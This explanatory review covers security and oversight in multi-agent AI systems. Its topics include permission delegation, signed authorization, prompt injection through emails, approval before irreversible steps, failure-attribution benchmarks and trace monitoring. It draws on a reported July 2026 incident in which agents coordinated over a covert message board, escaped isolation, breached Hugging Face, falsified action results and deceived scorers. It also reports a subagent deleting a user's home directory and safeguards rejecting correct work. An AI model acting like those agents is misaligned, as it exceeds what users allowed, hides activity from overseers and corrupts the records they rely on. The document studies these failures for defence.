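A strong subagent can hide the loss of a user's constraint in handoffs. When GPT-5.6 Sol played every role, the constraint weakened or vanished in 44.7% of the multi-agent runs, but the agents took a reserved action in only 1.0% of the runs with a hierarchy. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and gave the work to the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9%. As a subagent, Sol had mostly held back even when its handoffs lost the constraint. Pairing a strong lead with a cheaper subagent is common, and testing the strong model alone wouldn't reveal the risk.

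Xu and colleagues also recount a July 2026 case in which a user asked a Codex agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorized. With access to only that folder, the subagent could not have done as much harm, however the handoff was worded.

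### Permissions that can only shrink

Many proposed systems therefore use software to enforce the rule that an agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add any. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) states that even in the worst case, when an attacker controls everything a model writes, the agent shouldn't be able to use more authority than someone explicitly delegated to it.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) represents an agent's permissions as a token. To delegate, an agent creates and signs a narrower token. Before an action, the software follows the chain of tokens back to the original. It checks every signature, that no step widened the permissions, and that no one has since withdrawn them. Each delegation also needs a rule that allows it and sets a maximum depth.

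This rule would stop the 40 emails if the software applies it to the right permissions. The mail agent is normally allowed to send emails. If the software checks only the mail agent's permissions, the mail agent becomes a confused deputy, because the orchestrator can use it to send emails that the orchestrator isn't allowed to send itself. For this job, the software has to limit the mail agent to actions that both agents are allowed to take, which excludes sending.

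The rule can also block a sensible arrangement. The owner may have deliberately barred the agent that reads strangers' emails from sending any. Under strict shrinking, that agent could never pass a finished reply to the mail agent to send, even with the owner's approval. She would have to give the mail agent permission herself. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) allows for such cases with delegations that apply only under certain conditions, or only when several parties authorize them.

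Xu and colleagues tested two ways to enforce a user's limits. Both start with a separate agent that reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes one rule per tool. For the shop, the rules might be these:

| Tool | Permitted use | When |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Messages about gift cards | Now |
| Save draft | Replies to those messages | Now |
| Send mail | Those replies | After the owner approves |
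| Delete mail | None | Never |

The software gives every attempted action two scores. The action scores 0 for scope if it fits the permitted use, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. It scores 0 for timing if the rule is "now", 1 if it needs approval and 2 if the rule is "never". The software allows the action if the higher score is 0, asks the user if it is 1 and refuses if it is 2. Sending a gift card reply scores 0 for scope and 1 for timing, so the software asks the user. Sending a reply to someone who never wrote to the shop scores 2, so the software refuses.

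The two methods keep the rules in different places. In one, each agent passes the rules on with the task and can tighten them. This prevented all the reserved actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the attempted actions that the task required, and completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they made the rules too strict.

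In the other method, the rules stay in one place outside the agents, and the software checks every action against them. This reduced reserved actions in all six combinations of models, though not to zero. Overall completion fell by only 1.6 points, and the checks added 6.6% to 19.3% to the tokens that the working agents used. Keeping the rules in one place is similar to writing each summary from the full record, which worked better than building on the previous summary.

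Two test conditions probably made the central method's results look better than they would in practice. The requests clearly stated which actions the user had reserved, but real users often don't do this. The software also granted every approval request automatically, so the completion figures don't reflect work that would have waited for an answer or that a user would have refused. However, a careful user might have stopped some of the remaining reserved actions.

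Even perfectly enforced permissions can't stop every leak. Suppose the owner lets the mail agent answer customers, and one customer hides an instruction in his email to include the other customers' addresses in the reply. Permissions don't block this reply, because the agent is allowed to write to him. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if an outsider can see a destination the agent is allowed to use, no check that ignores the content and amount of what the agent sends there can prevent a leak. The system therefore has to check the text itself as well as the permissions.

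### What a signature proves

Agents sometimes hand tasks to agents at other companies. The shop might hire an outside firm to send its mail, so the mail agent would run on another company's computers. The Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025, defines how such agents find each other and exchange tasks.

*A2ABreak* (2026) describes how version 1.0.0 works. The shop's agent first fetches the mail agent's "agent card", a file in which the mail agent states its own identity, skills, address and login requirements. Signing the card is optional. The shop's agent then logs in by one of the methods the card lists. The login identifies the shop's agent to the mail agent, but it doesn't identify the owner or any other agent that gave the shop's agent the order.

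The protocol's guide for businesses says that agents must check authorization before sensitive actions, but according to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the guide doesn't specify how.

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built one possible method and tested it with attacks. In their simulated health insurance claim, a patient's agent authorizes a reimbursement, a hospital's agent confirms the treatment and an insurer's agent decides. Every agent signs its own requests. A separate record of what the patient's agent authorized, sealed with a secret key, travels along the chain.

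The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, which included impersonating a sender, changing the amount and resending an old request. The attack it missed gave the hospital permission to approve reimbursements. It got through because the check covered only which agents were in the chain and in what order, and didn't compare one agent's permissions with the next one's. Donno and colleagues tested this check on its own, so an outsider without the key might not have been able to fool the complete system.

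In a further experiment, the hospital's agent itself was dishonest. It changed the authorized amount from €120 to €9,000, resealed the record and signed its request as usual. The request passed every check. All the agents used the same key to seal the record, so the insurer's agent could tell that a trusted participant had sealed it, but not that the patient's agent had agreed to the amount.

Donno and colleagues conclude that such systems need a record that can be traced to whoever first gave the permission. The patient's agent could sign the amount with a private key that no other agent has. The hospital's agent could still pass the record on but couldn't change it without invalidating the signature.

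This kind of provenance would help the shop, because the mail agent could require the owner's own signature before sending. But a signature doesn't show that a request is sensible. A signature on "up to €120" doesn't prove that the hospital treated anyone, and the owner's signature on 40 replies doesn't prove that she read them.

### Keeping planted text away from decisions

Permissions and signatures don't stop a stranger's text from influencing what an agent does with the authority it has. Tagging messages and warning agents about self-spreading text can help, but both depend on how the model responds. Some designs rely on separation instead.

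In the shop, one model would receive only the owner's request and write a fixed program: read each email, sort it, look up the order and save a draft. A second model, with no tools, would read the emails and could return only limited values, such as an order number or a category from a list. Ordinary software would run the program, track which values came from an email and check them before using them. An email containing the instruction "forward all messages to this address" therefore couldn't add a step to the program.

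An instruction hidden in an email could still get that email put in the wrong category, which matters if one of the categories triggers a refund. This design also requires a plan that someone can write before reading the mail. If the owner tells the agent to do whatever each customer asks, she has let strangers choose the actions, and separating the models doesn't change that.

### Caps on the total

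A permitted action can still do harm if agents repeat it too often. The tests of shared limits showed that agents may ignore a cap even when they know about it, so software has to enforce it. The cap also has to cover all the agents together. If the owner allows each agent 50 emails and the orchestrator starts ten subagents, the subagents can send 500. With a shared budget of 50, an orchestrator that gives one subagent 20 has 30 left for the others. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes similar budgets, which shrink along with permissions as agents pass them down.

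Limits on time or steps are blunt, because a large job needs a large allowance. Shaikh and colleagues describe a checking agent that made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes, until a person stopped the run. Its step limit was high because the job was big, and safeguards that counted errors did not trigger because every call succeeded.

The developers now stop an agent when it makes no progress, for example after four identical calls. But progress is hard to measure. An earlier version of their system compared the errors from consecutive repair attempts and stopped the agent if nothing had changed. In some cases it compared only the name of the failed check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four faults or none, so the system always stopped the agent on the third round. In one run, a component had gone from crashing to failing five tests and then two when the system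 stopped the repairs. Both remaining tests needed only a single missing entry to pass. All six components had worked at one point in that run, but only three worked at the end.

### Approval before irreversible steps

The owner can delete a bad draft but can't take back a sent email, so the natural time to ask her is before sending. In the tasks by Xu and colleagues, 99% of the reserved actions were irreversible.

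An approval should cover the exact messages and recipients, because otherwise the orchestrator could change a reply after the owner has approved it. The owner's answer also has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent posted a GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

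People also approve things they shouldn't. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, warns that agents' polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions. The shop's software should therefore show the owner the emails themselves rather than the orchestrator's summary. Even then, she may stop reading carefully long before the fortieth email.

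OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode that asks the user fewer questions. A second model reviews actions that need extra permissions, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, preliminary experiments suggest that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it was tested on. However, the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots.

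### Doing the same thing twice

Suppose the owner approves the replies and the mail agent sends one, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The orchestrator tries again, and the customer gets the same apology twice. Every check worked, but none stopped the duplicate because the email was authorized both times.

Engineers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. "Set the discount to 10%" is idempotent, while "send this email" is not. Engineers usually attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can recognize and ignore repeats. This is harder with agents, because an agent that retries may reword the email, and the mail system will then treat it as a new one. A key that names the action, such as "gift card reply to customer 17", would solve this, but a developer has to foresee the action to create the key, and agents often decide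 what to do only as they work.

Shaikh and colleagues found problems of this kind in their study of 147 incidents on one company's platform. In one case, the software started the same task six times over four hours without clearing a log between attempts, and the log accumulated 21 events. The agent could not pass a test that expected exactly one event, however good its code was. The researchers propose a ledger that records the effects of actions and detects repeats, but they haven't built it yet.

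### When the safeguards block good work

Shaikh and colleagues were most surprised by how often the platform's own safeguards caused failures. In twelve incidents, these safeguards rejected correct work. The agents complied with the rejection, tried again and were rejected again, until they had used up their budget or the component had failed permanently.

In the most expensive case, the platform misdiagnosed a fault and restricted the repairing agent to the wrong files. The agent couldn't read or change the file that contained the fault, and it spent 107 turns without completing a change. In another case, a check rejected a standard way of using a programming framework 16 times across four services. A third run passed all its tests and an independent agent's check, but failed because the platform required records that this type of run never produces.

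The developers now test the safeguards as well as the agents. When the platform starts, it runs 13 checks on work known to be correct, and stops if any check rejects it. The developers also delete any check that doesn't catch the fault it was designed for when they introduce that fault deliberately.

They also changed the file restrictions so that an agent gets access to a file after the platform has refused it twice, reasoning that an agent that keeps asking is probably right. That makes sense for a repair tool working from an uncertain diagnosis. It would be a poor rule for access to the owner's mail, because a hijacked agent can repeat a request as easily as any other agent. Developers need to separate limits that are only guesses about what the task requires from limits that a person set on purpose.

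The study can't show how common such failures are, because it covers one unusually strict platform and the team that built the platform also diagnosed the incidents. It also can't measure how much the remedies help, because it had no comparison group.

### Training and isolation

After the July incident, OpenAI changed its models' training and the places where they run. It found that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with, and in August it was building training environments to teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions. Other environments teach agents to keep to their original task and permissions even when they encounter exposed passwords or persuasive peers.

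The mail agent cannot determine from the words "Send these replies" whether the owner agreed, so this training will probably work best alongside a reliable record of where each instruction came from.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, rather than look for ways around it as they did in July. OpenAI now rewards a model for correctly recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But if the developers don't know whether a task is possible, they can't easily tell whether a model was right to stop or gave up too soon.

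Isolation doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. The July agents had no direct access to the internet, but they reached it through the package store, which was connected to it. OpenAI has removed that store from the affected research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw shouldn't be enough to get out. A subagent in such an environment couldn't send the shop's mail without a route to a mail server. But an agent needs access to some services to be of much use, and each of them is a possible way out.

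After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same kind of task. OpenAI says this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the ChatGPT product's system prompt and supporting software. The technical report gives a similar figure for the Codex setup, compared with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

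OpenAI gives only the relative drop. If half the agents had tried to compromise infrastructure before, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.5%, or 50 agents out of 10,000. That could still be enough for an incident like July's, where one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. The comparison also changes the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Still, the result suggests that a model can behave very differently in a test environment and in a finished product. A company that uses the bare model in its own system may therefore not get the same protection.

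### The price in cooperation

Agents that distrust each other's instructions may also refuse reasonable ones. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and the researchers sent one of them a message designed to make the group cause an explosion. The group avoided the explosion in 76.7% of runs without any defense, and in about 87% with safety instructions in the agents' prompts.

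The researchers then gave agents unusual but harmless requests. Agents accepted 87.1% of them without safety instructions, 52.3% when told to beware of suspicious messages, and 60.7% when also told to actively resist such messages.

Another defense avoided this drawback. The researchers gave each agent a false memory of having received a malicious message and handled it safely, which they called a "vaccine". The best version raised the share of runs without an explosion to 90.0%, and agents still accepted 87.6% of the harmless requests. This may be because the false memory showed agents what an attack looks like, while a general warning made them suspicious of anything odd.

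These models are now old, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Newer studies measure how much a limit reduces the useful work agents do. Muruaga tested a system that checks each request against everything the agents have done in the session, because two permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that read planted text, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. The agents' success at their real tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

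Of the two methods Xu and colleagues tested, one lowered scores by 1.6 points overall and the other by up to 36.3 points. The studies used different tasks and threats, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems, but they show that the loss in performance varies widely with the design. Limits reduce performance most when they depend on a guess, such as what a later agent will need or which messages look suspicious, and less when the software can check an action against what the user asked for.

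### Official guidance

Public guidance supports many of these limits but leaves much of the detail to developers. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for AI agents, published in December 2025, includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. For the communication risk, *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, recommends signed messages, connections in which both sides prove their identity, and protection against replayed messages. In the shop, it was already clear that the order to send the replies came from the orchestrator, so these measures would only confirm that.

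On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own tools and permissions. TechInformed reports that it advises organizations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. An owner who followed this advice would let her agents draft replies for some time before letting them send any.

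More specific standards are still in preparation. In August 2025, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including some for multi-agent systems. It has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, but still says it will develop the controls. A separate NIST center has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, according to Pillsbury's *NIST AI agent standards*.

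## How can people see what agents tell one another?

Limits and permissions stop some bad instructions. For the rest, people depend on the trace, the stored record of what agents told one another and what they did. The trace can help people find the source of a failure or notice one while there is still time to stop it.

### What a trace has to hold

Suppose the shop's owner discovers that 31 customers have paid an extra charge for gift cards, although she had asked only for a discount fix. To find out why, she needs a record of every delegation with the sender, the receiver, the parent task (the larger task it was part of), the full delegated prompt, the receiver's actions and its result. A shortened version might look like this:

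| Task | Parent | Sender and receiver | Delegated prompt | Actions and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Owner to orchestrator | "Reloading the checkout page applies the discount twice. Fix it and publish the fix." | Changed two files; "Done" |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator to tester | "Run the checkout tests. Don't publish anything." | Ran the tests; "All pass, but a gift card still counts twice" |
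| 3 | 1 | Orchestrator to publisher | "Publish the new version. The owner has approved this release." | Published it; wrote "approved release, gift card error fixed" in the log |
| 4 | None | Owner to accounts agent | "Keep customer accounts correct after every release." | Read the log; started task 5 |
| 5 | 4 | Accounts agent to billing agent | "Charge the customers whose gift cards counted twice." | Charged 31 customers |

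Software can rebuild the tree of delegation by placing each task under its parent. Tasks 2 and 3 go under task 1, and task 5 goes under task 4, which leaves two separate trees because the accounts agent learned of the release from the log and not from another agent's prompt. To connect task 4 to task 3, a trace also has to record what each agent read in a shared channel and who wrote it.

The owner can now work backwards from the charge. The accounts agent relied on the log entry, which repeated the approval in task 3's prompt. The orchestrator wrote that prompt, and its only sources were the owner's request and the tester's report. Neither contained approval for a release that changes gift cards. The orchestrator therefore introduced the false claim when it handed the task to the publisher, and the later agents passed it on.

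If the trace recorded only the agents' outputs, the owner would see a test report, a release and a charge, but she couldn't tell whether the publisher had received the approval or made it up.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fuller records help in diagnosing failures. The study collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with each agent's complete input, its output, the raw results from its tools and the setup of the whole system. An AI agent that searched these records correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs and the responsible agent in 66%. Without the inputs and the system description, those figures fell to 17% and 54%.

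### Which agent failed, and at which step?

Five records are easy to read, but real traces can run to hundreds of steps. Researchers are therefore trying to automate the search, which they call failure attribution. A model gets the trace of a failed run and has to name the agent and the step responsible. (MAST's automated judge labels kinds of failure instead.)

Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), is the benchmark that established the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. It has 184 failed runs. The decisive step in each is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because an agent may act many times in one run and a guess can pick the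 right agent but the wrong step.

In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran the early methods with newer models and added one of their own. Much as the owner did, CoLFA starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details, such as an unusual number, back through the trace. A model then reads those steps in detail, along with an outline of the rest. The table shows how often each method found the exact step on Who&When.

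| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one prompt | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| Best other method tested | 41% | 45% | 44% |
| CoLFA | 45% | 47% | 46% |

CoLFA led the best other method by only four to six runs out of 184. Its larger advantage is that, with the first two models, it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate alternative across the study's two benchmarks.

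In the Who&When tests, the models also had the correct answer to the original task, which a developer often doesn't have. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) does not use that answer. It picks out the handoffs that seem to matter and checks whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error in each. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A method that only tracked where the information came from would find the link between the two steps but not the misreading.

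Information about which steps depended on which gave mixed results in tests, but adding the judgments about handoffs raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where this was tested. The analysis cost only about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs.

Averaged over five sets of runs, BLADE identified the step that caused the failure 57.6% of the time and the agent responsible 66.8% of the time. But three of those sets come from Who&When Pro, whose makers, according to *ReCast* (2026), inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The cause is therefore certain, but such errors seem much easier to find. On runs of one agent system, Magentic-One, BLADE found the step 81% of the time when the error was planted and 31% when it arose naturally. The natural failures also had much longer traces, which probably explains part of the gap.

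Long traces are hard for every method. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. In one failure, a travel agent read nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but did not correct the hotel price.

Their own method found the exact step in 24.1% of these runs, and CoLFA did about as well, with 22% and 24% on two models. On a sample of 200 runs, Zhang and colleagues' method reached 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. Scores for naming the agent look higher than they should. Their method was right 51% of the time, but always choosing the agent most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40% of the time.

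People often disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators studied the same long trace, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the benchmark came out, but a model's answer may still be defensible when it differs from the official one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that allows for more than one view of who was at fault.

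Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose the shop had a reviewing agent to confirm approvals, and it let the false one through. Under the Who&When rule, the orchestrator still made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the run could have recovered until it missed the mistake. A developer might reasonably fix either agent.

A better test of an attribution is to change the suspected step and run the system again. When Chen and colleagues did this, step accuracy rose from 30% to 33%. People want attributions mainly to help them fix systems, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether theirs do.

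### Alarms before the breach

All these methods start from a run that someone already knows has failed. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was a harder test, because people first had to notice that something was wrong.

OpenAI's staff came across the agents' improvised communication at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced the activity to agents using the package store as a message board. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also covers this decision.

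After the store broke down in early July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. But the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the board was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of these signals. The failure resembles a bad handoff between agents, since one group of people had information that another group needed.

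OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but they weren't running on these tests. An alarm about unusual use of login details exposed the activity on July 19, eight days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then.

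OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach is dated from when data was first extracted, at 04:38 UTC on July 11, the alert would have come before the agents found the Hugging Face login details they used.

This estimate benefits from hindsight. It describes OpenAI's current monitoring, which the company expanded after the incident. OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior when reviewing old records. A monitor that finds a known incident might miss one that looks different.

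The estimate also doesn't include a false alarm rate, which affects whether people act on real alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, 20,000 runs would produce about 20 false alarms. On June 27, responders investigated a genuine alarm and traced it to the right cause, but the test continued.

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the test kept running unless someone saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

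Chain-of-thought monitoring is now mandatory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the more capable Astra models, it is mandatory for all tool use.

### What it took to read the record

After OpenAI learned of the attack, it still had to find out what the agents had said. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long.

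The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, and OpenAI did not charge them for the roughly $400,000 worth of computation they used on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often with one agent managing a large tree of subagents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check fully.

Some of the fields in the shop's table were missing here. The board didn't link each message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so the investigators had to match the two themselves. They also had to reconstruct the time of each action. To check how complete the transcripts were, they searched them for the actions that had posted 100 randomly chosen messages. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

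The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. One analyst's account of this didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that, because other agents on the board had approved the behavior, the first analyst might have made it sound too serious. METR found no sign that the analysts were lying but can't rule it out.

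The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had falsified the results of some of their own actions in about 7% of them. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, while METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had provided. Both found little sign that agents were trying to fool people. Still, a trace is good evidence only if agents can't tamper with the software that writes it.

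### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The agreed questions and period excluded the first message boards in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and response, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't test whether changing one condition would change how its agents behaved.

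OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms isn't really independent, because OpenAI also decides whether to invite the investigators back after the next incident. Some wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of official accident investigators.

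METR partly concedes the point. It took no payment apart from the free computation, but it says it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and it credits OpenAI with inviting the team back twice and supplying much broader data after earlier drafts described gaps. The report is therefore much better evidence about what agents did on the board in one week than about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

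### Plans that no single trace reveals

A monitor that reads one trace at a time can miss a plan divided among many agents. PHASEONE, the agent that handed out much of the work on the board, once asked others to list the routes out of a computer network. It wanted to find a way to swap impossible test programs for easier ones, but someone reading only that assignment would struggle to guess this. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign hid their purpose from Claude in a similar way.

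This was less of an obstacle in July than it could have been, because many agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning. One called it a "covert mailbox among agents", and a monitor needed only one such trace to raise an alarm. Agents that didn't mention the board in their reasoning would be harder to catch.

The best approach is to monitor the whole tree of delegation, including whatever agents read and write in shared channels. Monitors can then combine weak signs from many agents. Suppose 1% of agents doing ordinary work create oddly named folders in a shared store. Among 1,200 agents, about 12 should do this, so a single case means little. If 60 do it in one evening, something has probably changed.

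The change might be harmless. Copies of one model tend to react alike, so a broken server could make many agents create the same odd folders at once. A count like this can help people decide where to look, but someone still has to read the messages. OpenAI's new rules for escalating incidents list unauthorized coordination between agents or between separate runs as a possible reason to escalate, so staff would no longer have to judge its importance from scratch.

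### Messages too compressed to read

The first message on the main board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was asking for suggestions because no other part of its target program used the output of the flaw it had to exploit, which made the flaw seem useless. People found such messages harder to understand than the agents did. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

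It helps to read a message together with the reasoning of the agents that wrote and received it. METR reconstructed most of its account this way. The agents' reasoning was often terse, like their messages, but usually clear enough to follow. OpenAI found that agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning even about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

That openness may not last. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and suggests this may be one reason the agents didn't seem to worry about a scorer reading theirs. If developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked good, the models might learn to write it whatever they were doing.

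Developers can also reduce agents' need to compress their messages by giving them an official channel, which, unlike a folder name, has room for full sentences. A model could translate shorthand for human readers, but they would then depend on the translation being accurate and not too charitable.

### Monitors built from the same model

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and did most of the reading for the investigation. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, accept their excuses or, in the worst case, cooperate with them. METR raises all three concerns but has direct evidence only for the second.

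Using a model from another company may help less than hoped, because models from different companies share some mistakes. METR found that better prompts reduced some of its analysts' problems. It still thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no team of people could have read that much material in six days.

People can still read a random sample of the original traces and compare their own judgments with the monitor's. A sample of only the traces the monitor flagged would not show what it missed.

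A company can also test a monitor by adding known misconduct to old traces, then checking how much of it the monitor reports and how seriously it describes each case. The description matters as much as the count, because METR's analysts sometimes found the right event and then played it down. But BLADE was far better at finding planted errors than natural ones, so a monitor would probably do better on such a test than in a real incident.
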